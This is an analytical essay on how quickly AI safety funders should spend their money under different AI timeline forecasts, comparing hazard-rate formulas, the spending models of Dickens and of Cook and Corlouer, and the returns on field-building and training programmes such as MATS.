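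To meet the survey's AGI milestone, AI has to be on sale, outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. AI could transform the world before meeting all these conditions. The institute also asked about AI's impact by 2040, which is closer to what a funder needs to know. Experts on average gave a 35% chance that the impact would be at least comparable to that of agriculture. This implies a hazard of about 3% a year, compared with 1.7% a year until 2039 for the AGI milestone.

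The shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

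Their main new evidence was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

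| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Implied hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Outperforms most professionals in all non-physical jobs | Median 2050, if this century | 2.9% |
| Same survey, superforecasters | Same | Median 2047, if this century | 3.3% |
| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster | Fully automated coding at the leading company | 60% by January 2030 | 27% |
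| Lifland and colleagues | Automates all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | 38–92% |

If η is 1, a funder using the hazards in the last row would grant between a third and three-fifths of its fund in the coming year.

The forecasts differ only partly because they use different milestones. Automating all white-collar work is at least as hard as reaching AGI as the institute defines it, yet the AI Futures forecasters think it could well happen two decades before the experts' median date. But these forecasters assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. A funder has to account for the chance of a slowdown, so it should use a lower hazard rate than theirs.

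Recent experience favours the shorter timelines. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, since what they expected in six months took six to 18. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, for example, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. This is a good reason to shorten the experts' timelines, though underestimating 18 months of progress does not show that a 2050 median is wrong by 20 years.

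Short timelines are also unstable. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Lifland's median for fully automated coding from early 2032 to mid-2030. A funder who treated that median as the date when money becomes useless would have had to raise its spending rate from about 12% to 17%. Shortly before, forecasters had been moving to later dates. Among those tracked in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), only Todd moved to an earlier date across 2025, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier one. A funder should not assume that the latest trend will continue, because a forecaster who could predict their next revision should already have made it.

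### Planning for several timelines at once

Suppose a funder thinks the four-year and 24-year medians are equally likely to be right. The fund's expected useful life is 5.6 years on one view and 29.5 on the other, which averages 17.6 years. If η is 1, the best spending rate is therefore 5.7% a year. Averaging the two spending rates, 17.8% and 3.4%, would give 10.6%, which is nearly twice as high. The long timeline has more influence because it contains more years in which the money could do good. Even a funder who is 90% confident in the four-year median should grant 12.5% a year instead of 17.8%.

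This calculation treats a year of grants as equally valuable on both timelines. A funder who thinks grants matter more when there is little time left, or expects other donors to pay for the later years, should spend faster. The conflict is smaller for projects that help on either timeline. Coefficient Giving says transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, but it thinks most of its work is worth doing even if transformative AI takes much longer. One of its teams plans specifically for short timelines, and the others hedge across different arrival dates.

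### A hazard is different from a deadline

If a funder knew that AI would arrive in exactly four years and make money useless, it would have no reason to keep a reserve beyond that date. With an η of 1, it should grant about a quarter of the fund in the first year, a third of what remains in the second, half in the third and everything in the fourth.

A funder that assumes a constant hazard with the same four-year median grants 17.8% of its remaining money each year and plans never to run out. At a 5% return, it still has about 60% of its original fund after four years. There is a 50% chance that transformative AI has not arrived by then, in which case the funder still needs this money. If AI has arrived, the money left on the day of its arrival was wasted. A funder that treats the median as a deadline avoids this waste but has a 50% chance of running out of money while its work is still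 needed.

Clear warning can turn a hazard into a deadline. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a "fire alarm" after which funders know exactly when AGI will arrive. Being able to spend 10% of their money in the last six months made the best plan 36% more valuable than it was with no alarm, and spending 20% in the last year made it 56% more valuable. With an alarm, funders in the model also spent faster beforehand. The benefit depends on recognising the alarm and having projects ready to fund, and a funder that normally takes months to approve a grant might miss a six-month window.

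### When the hazard rises and falls

The hazard is unlikely to stay constant. The expert survey's figures imply about 1.7% a year until 2039, 2.6% until 2050, 2.7% until 2065 and 2.0% for the rest of the century. The hazard is low at first because AI still has to improve. It falls later because decades without AGI would be evidence that AGI is harder to build than people thought.

A funder who puts only this year's hazard into the formula can get the spending rate badly wrong. Suppose the hazard is 1% a year for the next five years and 30% a year after that. If η is 1, the formula gives a spending rate of 1.5% today. But the fund's expected useful life is only about eight years, so the best rate is already close to 13%.

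A falling hazard has the opposite effect. The August forecast of automated coding implies a hazard of 27% a year until 2030 and 14% a year from then until 2035. Suppose the hazard then drops to 5% a year, and money becomes useless once coding is automated. Based on this year's hazard alone, the funder would spend 28% a year, but the best rate is 14% now. If coding has still not been automated, the best rate falls to 8% in 2030 and 5.5% from 2035.

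The expert survey's hazards change so gradually that they have little effect on the spending schedule. If the hazard stays at 2.0% after 2100, the best spending rate starts at 2.6%, reaches 2.8% around 2039 and falls to 2.5% by 2065. A funder who accepts that forecast can use a constant rate and lose almost nothing.

Dickens proved in 2020 that the spending rate should fall over time if the discount rate does, but could not settle how much a high discount rate today should raise current spending. In one of his calculations, a discount rate that started at 100% a year and then declined raised the best initial spending rate only from 0.10% to 0.11%. In another type of model, today's spending rate could equal today's discount rate. An AI safety funder who expects a few dangerous years followed by centuries of safety could therefore get a very low spending rate from one model and a high one from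 the other.

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a log-normal distribution for the arrival date, which gives a small chance that AGI takes several times longer than the median. With a ten-year median, the best plan is to spend 5% a year in the first decade and 1 to 2% a year afterwards if AGI has not arrived. With a 100-year median, the best plan is to spend nothing for the first 50 years and then about 1% a year. Spending nothing is never best under the simple formula with an η of 1, but it can be in this model because what matters is the total research finished before AGI arrives. A funder who is confident of having decades left can therefore invest first and pay for more research later.

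## Two models of how fast AI safety funders should spend

The spending-rate formula fits a charity whose grants do good in the year it makes them, such as one that buys malaria nets. AI safety research does most of its good when transformative AI arrives. Research done in 2031 helps if that happens in 2032, but comes too late if it happens in 2029. A funder therefore needs to model how much research and influence over AI developers will have built up by an unknown date. Two models from 2021 and 2022 do this. Both imply faster spending when timelines are short, but for similar short timelines one gives rates up to seven times as high as the other.

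### A fund with two chances to spend

Suppose a funder has 100 and spends x of it now. The rest grows by 50% and the funder spends it later. AI arrives before the later spending with probability p, and the chance that AI goes well is proportional to the square root of everything spent by then. Total spending is x if AI comes early. If AI comes late, it is x + 1.5(100 − x), or 150 − x/2. The funder wants to maximise

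p√x + (1 − p)√(150 − x/2)

At the best x, spending slightly more now gains as much in the early case as it loses in the late one:

p/√x = (1 − p) / (2√(150 − x/2))

The last column of the table shows the best x under a different model, in which each round of spending does separate good equal to the square root of the amount spent in that round. In this model, AI's early arrival cancels only the second round.

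| Chance that AI comes early | Best x if spending accumulates | Best x if each round does separate good |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 45 |
| 20% | 33 | 51 |
| 30% | 81 | 58 |
| 35% | 100 | 61 |

When each round of spending does separate good, the funder always wants to spend a fair amount in both rounds, so the best x changes slowly with p. When spending accumulates, only the total matters, and uncertainty about the date is the only reason to spread it out. For small p, the best x is roughly 600 times the square of the odds p/(1 − p), so doubling the odds of an early arrival nearly quadruples the best x. From p = 1/3 upwards, the funder should spend everything now.

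The best budget also varies widely with p because budgets far from the best one do almost as well. If p is 20%, spending either 7 or 81 instead of 33 lowers the expected chance of success by only 2%. A funder who plans for a p of 10% when it is actually 30% lowers that chance by 7.5%. Funders with moderately different timelines can therefore have very different best budgets, but either could adopt the other's with little loss in the expected chance of success.

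### Dickens's model

In *Giving now vs. later for existential risk*, Dickens (2020) compared several simple models and found that neither option was clearly better. Giving later was better in the simplest model, but a growing movement and more spending by outsiders were reasons to give now. If spending could reduce the risk only temporarily, the best plan was to spend part of the budget in every period. Models in which the risk continues from year to year were too hard to solve unless the funder could spend on only two dates, a century apart.

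Dickens (2021), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, made the problem solvable by replacing the continuing risk with a single event, the arrival of AGI. In the model, if donors have paid for enough safety research by then, the AGI is friendly, and otherwise everyone dies. The arrival date and the amount of research needed are both unknown, and each follows a log-normal distribution.

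All donors act as one fund and decide once a decade how much to spend, for two centuries. Until AGI arrives they can spend only on safety research, which money buys instantly and in any quantity. They invest the rest. The best plan maximises the average, over all possible arrival dates, of

chance that there is enough research × log(money left)

If the median date for AGI is 2050, the funder spends nothing while AGI is very unlikely to arrive within the decade. Spending peaks at about 30% of the fund per decade, or 3% a year, within a few decades of the median date. It then falls, because under a log-normal distribution a long wait without AGI suggests that AGI is still far off. If the median is ten years away, spending peaks at 5% a year.

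These rates are low mainly because the funder wants money left over after AGI. In a comment on the essay, William Kiely objected that an altruist should maximise the chance of friendly AGI, since leftover money hardly matters next to the value of the whole future. Dickens replied that the first version of the model had done that, and that it made the question trivial, because donors should obviously spend a lot on safety research if money can buy nothing else. Kiely suggested splitting the money into one fund for AI safety and another for other causes, each with its own spending rate. This seems right for donors who have already set money aside for AI safety, and Dickens's published rates are probably too low for them.

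Another problem with the logarithm is that the answer depends on the units of money. Suppose donors with $10 billion can spend half of it to improve the odds of survival. If money is measured in dollars, the spending is worthwhile for a relative improvement of 3%, but if it is measured in billions of dollars, the improvement has to be at least 43%. Dickens's finding that shorter timelines call for faster spending is more reliable than the model's percentages.

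The results also depend heavily on how fast unspent resources grow. When a reader asked about people instead of money, Dickens ran the model with a 20% yearly return on building the field's capacity, starting from 1% of the capacity needed. With a median AI timeline of 2050, the best plan was to only build capacity until 2050.

### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer's funder also controls all the money for AI safety, but tries only to maximise the chance that AGI goes well, so leftover money has no value. The model tracks three stocks: money (M), research (R) and influence (I). Research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models that the community can deploy. Influence is the community's control over how AI develops, through anything from personal connections to legislation.

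If the funder spends x a year on research and y on influence, in millions of dollars, the stocks change each year by

money: rM − x − y

research: x^0.3 − 0.03R

influence: c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

The exponents, 0.3 for research and 0.2 for influence, are guesses, and they imply steeply diminishing returns. Doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more research, so $100 million a year for ten years buys five times as much research as $1 billion in a single year. The exponents correspond to η values of 0.7 and 0.8, respectively.

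The last term in each of the two lower lines is decay. Research from 2022 keeps about 79% of its value until 2030, while influence keeps only 14%, because people change jobs and new AI companies appear. Influence also gets more expensive as others compete for it, and c measures this change. The authors guess that a dollar in 2022 bought 60% as much influence as in 2015, and that it will eventually buy 2% as much. But a community that already has influence finds it easier to gain more, which the factor I^0.3 represents.

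Research and influence combine into one measure of preparedness, S:

S = (0.6 × R^0.3 + 0.4 × I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

Each can partly replace the other, but a funder does best with some of both. The chance of success if AGI arrives at time t is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

Q(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

Here l sets how steep the curve is, and S₀ is the preparedness that gives a 50% chance. The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximises Q(t), averaged over the possible arrival dates and discounted by 2% a year.

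The table gives the best average spending rate from 2022 to 2030 for three median AGI arrival dates and three levels of difficulty. On the "easy", "medium" and "hard" settings, the chance of success if AGI had arrived immediately was about 25%, 10% and 4%. The figures in brackets show how much better the best plan does than spending 4% a year forever.

| Difficulty | 2030 median | 2040 median | 2050 median |
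|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38% better) | 18% (18%) | 15% (12%) |
| Medium | 30% (39%) | 12% (15%) | 10% (12%) |
| Hard | 35% (12%) | 8% (6%) | 5% (2%) |

All of these are above the 3% or less that the authors thought the community was spending at the time. They concluded that funders should spend at least 5% a year, and in some cases up to 35%.

The hard setting has both the highest and the lowest spending rate because of the S-shaped curve. If the curve is equally steep in each setting, an extra unit of preparedness adds about five times as much to the chance of success at 25% as at 4%. A funder starting at 4% therefore has to raise preparedness a lot before money does much good. It is better to let the fund grow first if AGI is decades away. There is no time for that if AGI is close, so the funder has to spend quickly to have any hope of reaching the steep part of the curve.

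The model only occasionally supports betting on long timelines when AGI is expected soon. Funders sometimes argue for this bet on the grounds that nothing they do now could help in time, but it makes sense only if the problem is very hard and becomes tractable after a few decades of preparation, the discount rate is low, and influence either stays cheap or does not matter much. Conversely, spending fast despite a median AGI forecast of 2050 can make sense if research is a poor substitute for influence and the price of influence is rising quickly.

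The best plan was usually 5 to 15% better than spending only the interest. The paper also shows how the chance of success varies with the size of the fund, which implies that this gain is worth about as much as having a tenth to a third more money. That is a large benefit from better timing alone, though the estimate depends on dozens of guessed inputs.

### Why the rates are so different

If the median AI timeline is eight to ten years, Dickens's model has funders spend 5% a year, and Cook and Corlouer's has them spend 25 to 35%. If the median is 2050, spending peaks at 3% a year in Dickens's model and is 5 to 15% in Cook and Corlouer's.

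Part of the gap comes from how fast the money grows. Cook and Corlouer start with growth of 20% a year, falling towards 8.5%, because they count the wealth of new donors as well as investment returns. Growth averages about 14% a year from 2022 to 2030, so a fund that spends 12% a year still gets bigger. In four of their nine cases the fund grows throughout the decade, even though they argue that funders should spend more. Spending only the interest in their model would mean spending 20% a year at first. With long timelines, the two models therefore differ less than their spending percentages suggest. With a 2030 median they conflict, because the fund shrinks by 11 to 21% a year in Cook and Corlouer's model, while 5% spending at an ordinary 5% return would keep it level in the other.

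The rest of the gap between the models comes from their assumptions about how useful money is shortly before AGI and after it. Dickens assumes donors can turn any amount of money into research immediately, so they can wait until the danger is near. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a funder who rushes to spend at the last minute wastes most of the money. This is more realistic, because researchers take years to train. It is less clear whether money left over after AGI should count. In a reply to ScienceMon (2025) in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, Cook guessed that money will probably not be useful after AGI, and that donors should therefore give faster.

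### Objections and replies

Trammell thought the 2022 model was roughly the right approach for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget, but said it contained mistakes large enough to make its numbers unreliable. For example, the model reduces the exponent on research spending from 0.3 to 0.05 after a "fire alarm", which is meant to make that spending less productive. But whether it does so depends on the units used for money. If the model counts in millions, a year's spending of $400 million produces about 4.5 times less research with the smaller exponent. If it counts in billions, the same spending produces 26% more.

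Cook accepted the criticism but replied that the error does not affect the main results, because they assume no spending after an alarm. The planned correction was to keep the original exponent and multiply the output by a constant, but Cook later said that the corrected results had never been computed. The gains of 36% and 56% from having an alarm come from the faulty part of the model, so funders should not rely on them. It is even unclear whether having an alarm raises or lowers earlier spending. The paper found an increase, but Cook has since said that if there will be many good ways to spend money after an alarm, following the main results would probably mean spending too fast.

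Trammell also questioned the assumption of a single funder. If several funders respond to each other, or AI companies respond to them, the problem becomes a game that quickly gets too complicated to solve. Cook thought a single funder was a good enough approximation, because AI safety donors share a goal and their work probably does little to change how much effort companies put into safety. But donors who share a goal can still prefer to let someone else pay for the early years, as in Trammell's own models of patient and impatient funders. The approximation suits a funder as large as Coefficient Giving better than it suits a small donor.

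Another reader thought the discount rate of 2% a year was much too high, since it excludes the risk from AI. The authors cite forecasts that imply an 18% chance of a global catastrophe this century, or only about 0.25% a year. They meant the 2% to include smaller disasters that would make the work useless and risks nobody has thought of. It can also represent the chance that someone else solves the problem first. A lower rate would reduce present spending.

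In an alternative model, the community has a stock of general capacity, such as skills and trust, and can "crunch" by using it up on urgent work. In all the model's results, crunching peaks after the single most likely arrival date for AGI. This follows from the growth rate of capacity, though one commenter wondered whether it was absurd enough to discredit the model. If capacity grows by 20% a year and the chance of AGI arriving falls by 10% from one year to the next, a unit of capacity held back for a year is worth 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 units now, so the result is only as believable as the 20% growth rate.

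The main results also treat every input as known, so Cook ran a follow-up in which nearly all the inputs were uncertain. The best constant spending rate was 4 to 6% a year, and the best plan with a single rate change was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These figures come from few samples, and they allow for spending after a fire alarm, so Trammell's units problem may affect them too. Still, they are better guidance than the 35% for a funder who does not know how hard AI safety is, and even these lower rates were above what the community was spending.

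The authors think the biggest weakness is how the model treats research that other people fund. Leaving this research out does no harm if there is little of it, but if there is a lot, the funder's spending schedule hardly matters. They also warn that their method does not always find the best schedule. A commenter added that the model assumes there are always more projects to fund, even if the good ones run out, whereas funders in 2022 may already have been paying for everything they thought worthwhile.

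Better forecasts help a funder mainly if it is very confident and wrong. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook 2022) compares a funder who expects AGI around 2027 with one who expects it around 2039. Switching from certainty in the later date to certainty in the earlier one, and changing the budget to match, made the plan about 40% better. Switching the other way made it 20% better. Changing the probability of either view by less than ten percentage points gained almost nothing, which fits the small example, where a moderately wrong x does little harm.

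### What has changed since 2022

Cook planned to rerun the model with less money and shorter timelines, but there seems to have been no full rerun. The original model's sensitivity tests still show which way newer inputs would move the result.

| Input | Change since October 2022 | Effect on the best spending rate |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Shorter | Faster |
| Total capital | Fell in late 2022, then rose | Slower at first, now faster |
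| Growth of capital | Fell in late 2022, then rose | Slower at first, now faster |
| Size of the field | Much larger | Slower if AGI is near, faster if it is far |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI timeline forecasts from several independent methods have moved earlier. The shortest median in the main results, 2030, was eight years away in 2022 and is now four, and the paper has no results for a median that close.

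The paper's funding estimates went out of date within weeks. It estimated that the effective altruism community's wealth had grown from $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion in 2022, or 21% a year. About $17 billion of that was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Without his fortune, growth was only 6 or 7% a year, and the $4 billion the paper allotted to AI safety falls to about $2 billion. Since then, the rising value of AI companies has probably more than made up for the loss. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the community's historical growth at 10 to 25% a year.

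In the model, faster growth leads to faster spending. Faster growth also makes waiting more rewarding, but the prospect of being much richer later matters more. The model treats all growth as proportional to the money not yet spent, as if each dollar granted now also reduced the number of future donors. If new donors will come regardless, the model overstates how much spending now reduces future funds. The authors tried a version with new donors arriving and doubted that it would change their advice much.

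When they built the model, they estimated that funders had spent about $365 million on AI safety in total. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit nearly three times that in 2026. The field's growth since then is a reason to move from the hard setting towards the easy one, although the AI systems that researchers have to make safe are also far more capable now. In the results table, going from hard to easy lowers the best rate from 35% to 25% with a 2030 median and raises it from 5% to 15% with a 2050 median.

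### Newer models

*Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines* (Dickens, May 2026) takes a much simpler approach. Early gifts have more time to produce further effects, while later gifts benefit from better information. A donor who cannot tell which matters more might aim to give equal amounts each year until AI arrives. The donor would give 20% of the original fund each year if AI is five years away, or 10% if it is ten years away. If both are equally likely, the donor gives 15% a year for five years and 5% a year for the next five. If the median estimate for AI's arrival is seven years away, the donor gives around 20% of the original fund in the first year and smaller amounts later.

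This is much faster than the 5% a year in Dickens's 2021 model, mainly because this model assumes money becomes worthless when AI arrives. In the example with two dates, a quarter of the fund is still unspent, and so wasted, if AI comes after five years. The model ignores investment returns. Dickens thinks an ordinary 5% return would make little difference, but a commenter expected 50 to 100% a year from funds that bet on AI.

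*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) considers when to use computing power, rather than donors' money, for safety research. In its model, how much researchers learn about safety depends on their share of computing power, not the amount they get. If philanthropy works similarly, a fixed sum buys less safety as the AI industry grows, which favours spending early.

None of the models gives extra weight to success in worlds where AI arrives later, but Forethought argues that funders should. By its rough estimate, if humans keep control of AI, the future is worth 30 to 50% more when AI takes over AI research by 2035 than when it does so by 2027, mostly because a few people are less likely to seize power. Forethought also expects donors to have more impact per dollar in the slower case, because it thinks that by 2027 the AI safety community will be rich but unable to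 spend most of its money well. In the small example, with a 30% chance that AI comes early, making success after a late arrival worth 40% more is enough alone to reduce the best early spending from 81 to 47.

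## Whether building the field early grows faster than invested money

Field-building is spending that adds people and organisations to AI safety instead of paying directly for research or policy work. Its supporters think it can grow the field faster than money invested in shares grows, because new researchers recruit and train others, much as an investment's returns earn further returns. Dickens tried a 20% yearly return on field-building in his 2021 model, but that figure was only an assumption.

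A field can grow quickly without earning its funders a return, so comparing its growth rate with the return on capital can mislead. Headcount rises whenever funders pay more salaries, and some researchers would have joined anyway. The return on a field-building grant comes from the value of the extra work it causes, minus the later cost of paying for that work. A $100,000 grant that leads to $300,000 of net value ten years later has earned 11.6% a year, which is more than shares earn. If the net value is only $150,000, the grant has earned 4.1% a year, and the funder would have done better buying shares.

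### What to fund early and what to fund late

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) described five ways the value of work depends on when it is done. Only one, nearsightedness, favours waiting. People see distant problems poorly, so someone who spends a decade on AI safety may work on the wrong part of it, or on something other researchers were about to solve.

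The other four factors favour starting early. Course setting means finding out that a field is heading in the wrong direction, which helps more the sooner it happens. Self-improvement covers lasting gains in skill or organisation, which bring more years of benefit if they come early. Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Serial depth matters when research has stages that cannot overlap, because adding people at the end does not make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of serial depth, because the business examples he knew suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

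He guessed that research done in 2014 on a specific risk might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. But an hour spent on recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work, while invested money would take two or three decades to buy twice as much labour. On these guesses, funders should pay for training and new organisations first and for most of the research later. They are only guesses, though, and the two kinds of spending are hard to separate. One early commenter pointed out that talk about doing research attracts people who like to talk, and that it takes interesting research to attract researchers.

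When Ord gave his advice, AI experts' median date for human-level AI was 2040, and he recommended more emphasis on growth and course setting for about a decade, followed by more direct research. That decade is over. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord puts his own median for transformative AI at 2038, with about a one in five chance that it comes within five years. He still sees great value in founding research fields and training students, because his 80% range runs from three years to a hundred. His example is Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill started in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income, and which more than 10,000 people have since joined. This example was picked in hindsight because it succeeded, so it is weak evidence about the average return.

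Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replied that uncertainty about when AI will arrive is a reason to do more direct work early. If AI arrives late, many other people will have had time to work on safety, but only those already in the field can prepare for an early arrival. He used median guesses from a few colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to compare work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at the 50 years after that. They guessed that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, and that the late scenario would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these three figures makes work on early arrival 3.3 times as valuable.

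His second model adds growth by assuming that a 1% boost to the work done so far keeps the total 1% higher forever. The value of new work then also depends on how much work each scenario has already received. The median guess was that late arrival had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. This reverses the first model's answer, making work on late arrival about 50% more valuable than work on early arrival. The guesses are old, however. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert survey implies that arrival in the next 20 years is about 0.7 times as likely as arrival in the following 50. Using 0.7 in place of 0.22 would raise the result to about 2, which favors early arrival. Researchers have also done much more work on early arrival since 2015, which lowers the result.

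### Models with people as well as money

*A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (Sempere and Trammell, 2021) treats people and money as separate resources. A movement combines the two to recruit members or to do direct work. It can also invest its money, and in one version of the model it can hire outsiders or have members take well-paid jobs and donate their earnings. Members leave at a steady rate, and labour becomes more productive as the economy grows.

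If the movement is patient enough, its membership eventually settles at a constant size, with recruits only replacing the people who leave. Spending on recruitment and spending on direct work both keep growing, but almost always at different rates, so one of them ends up with nearly the whole budget. When people are much scarcer than money, recruitment can take almost all of the budget, which Sempere and Trammell call "Ponzi-esque", though some members still do direct work. The Global Priorities Project's *How valuable is movement growth?* also starts from the premise that movement building cannot always be better than direct work.

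A field can therefore grow faster than invested money for a while, but not forever. The model does support field-building for another reason. A patient movement accumulates money faster than people, so its members' work becomes the scarcer resource. This result led Trammell to drop his 2020 argument that donations were still very valuable because effective altruism might run short of money again.

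Few AI safety funders meet the model's definition of patience, which is

δ < r − γη

With a 5% return, 2% growth in labour productivity (γ) and an η of 1, the discount rate has to be below 3%. If reasons other than AI account for 0.5 percentage points of that rate, the hazard of transformative AI must be below 2.5% a year, which means a median arrival date at least 28 years away. The model also leaves out a movement's ability to reduce existential risk, the main purpose of AI safety work.

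*Movement building and investing to give later* uses a simpler model in which spending can win over only people who are already open to an idea, and new people become open to it in proportion to how many already hold it. A funder who saves for decades may end up with a large fund and hardly anyone to recruit. Even in this model, the funder should often invest a large part of the money until there are enough people to spend it on.

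### How fast the field has grown

According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the field grew from about 400 full-time staff in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, or 40% a year. Technical staff doubled from 300 to 600, and staff in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work rose from 100 to 500. The fitted growth rate since 2010 was 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff.

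The author searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. Sorting the published lists by founding date gives:

| Founded | Technical organisations | Non-technical organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2016 | 5 | 6 |
| 2016–2020 | 11 | 13 |
| 2021 | 9 | 2 |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 |
| 2023 | 10 | 7 |
| 2024 | 15 | 11 |
| 2025, to September | 5 | 2 |

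The totals are rough. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical staff, not the ten listed. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought only about a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on relevant topics. The count also misses academics who work on safety outside dedicated organisations. Ryan Kidd, co-director of the training programme MATS, puts the whole field at 2,000 to 4,000 full-time staff. Double counting is also a problem. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) mentions one funder who appears in senior positions at four organisations. The lists probably leave out many groups that closed years ago, which would make past growth look faster than it was.

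Grants did not cause all of this growth. Technical organisations were already multiplying before ChatGPT made AI a popular topic at the end of 2022, with 23 founded in 2021 and 2022 compared with 16 in all earlier years. Publicity cannot explain that early growth, so grants and researchers' own concerns are more likely causes. Non-technical organisations multiplied later, in 2023 and 2024, when public interest was high. They include the UK's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and their American counterpart, which governments fund.

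Research papers suggest an even larger role for outsiders. AI safety's share of accepted papers at the three main machine-learning conferences rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a known link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of 954 in 2026. Early grants may still have contributed to the other 804, because, as Ord noted, early research can make a subject respectable enough for mainstream academics to join. Nobody has measured that effect. A funder who treats the field's whole growth rate as the return on its grants will overestimate that return, perhaps by a lot.

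### What a training programme produces

MATS, the largest AI safety fellowship, gives newcomers 12 weeks of research under an experienced mentor. MATS says its 446 fellows have co-written more than 150 papers over four years. Kidd reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 now work on AI safety, and that 10% founded a safety organisation or team. One of these organisations is Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Its chief executive says it almost certainly would not exist without MATS.

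Each additional fellow costs $40,800, by Kidd's figures. The cost may have risen since, because the computing budget went from $12,000 for the whole summer 2026 programme to $8,000 a month in the autumn.

These figures do not measure how many fellows would have entered the field without MATS. About 2,200 people applied for some 120 places in summer 2026, so the programme selects people who probably had other ways in. When MATS surveyed alumni in 2025 about how the fellowship had helped them, 32 of the 123 respondents mentioned better research or technical skills and 30 mentioned a stronger résumé. Better skills add to the field's output, but a stronger résumé may only change who gets a job. The alumni who responded were probably also more successful than average.

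In the survey, 33% to 40% of respondents from the two most recent groups had published something since taking part, compared with 64% to 100% in the earlier groups. Many fellows evidently need a year or more to publish, though the exact percentages are unreliable because most groups had fewer than 20 respondents.

### How long new organisations take

Organisations usually take longer to develop than individual researchers. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit founded in 2022, had 15 researchers in January 2026, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). It planned to have more than 30 within a year and to start training over 20 fellows annually. So it needed more than three years before a large grant could double its research staff and let it train others on that scale.

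Some safety organisations grow much faster than others. In the 2025 count, METR had 31 technical staff two years after its founding, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, had 29 after one year. But the median technical organisation founded in 2024 had three staff, and the median one founded in 2022 had only five. Small groups can do excellent research, but they cannot take on many trainees. A funder who starts ten organisations should expect one or two to become large employers within a few years.

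### Training under a 3-year and a 15-year timeline

Suppose a funder pays MATS's $40,800 per fellow, 80% of fellows go into AI safety, and half of those would have done so anyway. Each fellow then adds 0.4 researchers, so each extra researcher costs $102,000. Suppose also that new researchers need two years before their work is useful, and that 10% of them leave each year after that, the rate Dickens used for value drift in individuals.

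Someone still has to pay these researchers. Suppose a year of useful work costs $200,000 in salary and other expenses, and funders would pay $300,000 for it. The gain is $100,000 a year, and the alternative is to invest at a 5% return.

| | AI arrives in 3 years | AI arrives in 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Useful working years per extra researcher | 1 | 7.5 |
| Training cost per working year | $102,000 | $13,700 |
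| Total gain, in today's money | $86,000 | $523,000 |
| Gain per dollar of training | $0.85 | $5.13 |
| Yearly return on training | −1% | 40% |

With 15 years left, training earns far more than shares, and with three years left it loses money. Both columns assume that the funder knows when AI will arrive. If AI has the same chance of arriving each year and the median is three years away, the expected gain is $1.32 per dollar, because there is a fair chance that AI will arrive much later. A funder who expects AI soon but is unsure of the date can therefore still have reason to train people.

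The share of fellows who would have joined the field anyway matters as much as the timeline. If that share is 90% rather than 50%, each extra researcher costs $510,000, and training barely breaks even over 15 years and recovers only 17 cents per dollar over three years. Funders could learn much more about this share by following up applicants who narrowly missed a place, since many of them will have entered the field without the fellowship.

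Some kinds of field-building take even longer than a fellowship. Forethought thinks outreach to school and university students is worth much less if AI research is fully automated by 2027 than if that happens in 2035 or 2045. Research grants made in case AI arrives early also build the field, because the people they support can move on to other problems if it arrives late.

### Why the return may be lower

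Ord expected a movement to grow by more than 10% a year until it had reached most of the people who were naturally interested, and then to level off. A reader of the 2025 field count thought growth was already levelling off, though its author replied that the data covered only part of the year. MATS has about 18 applicants for every place, so there is no shortage of people who want to join the field.

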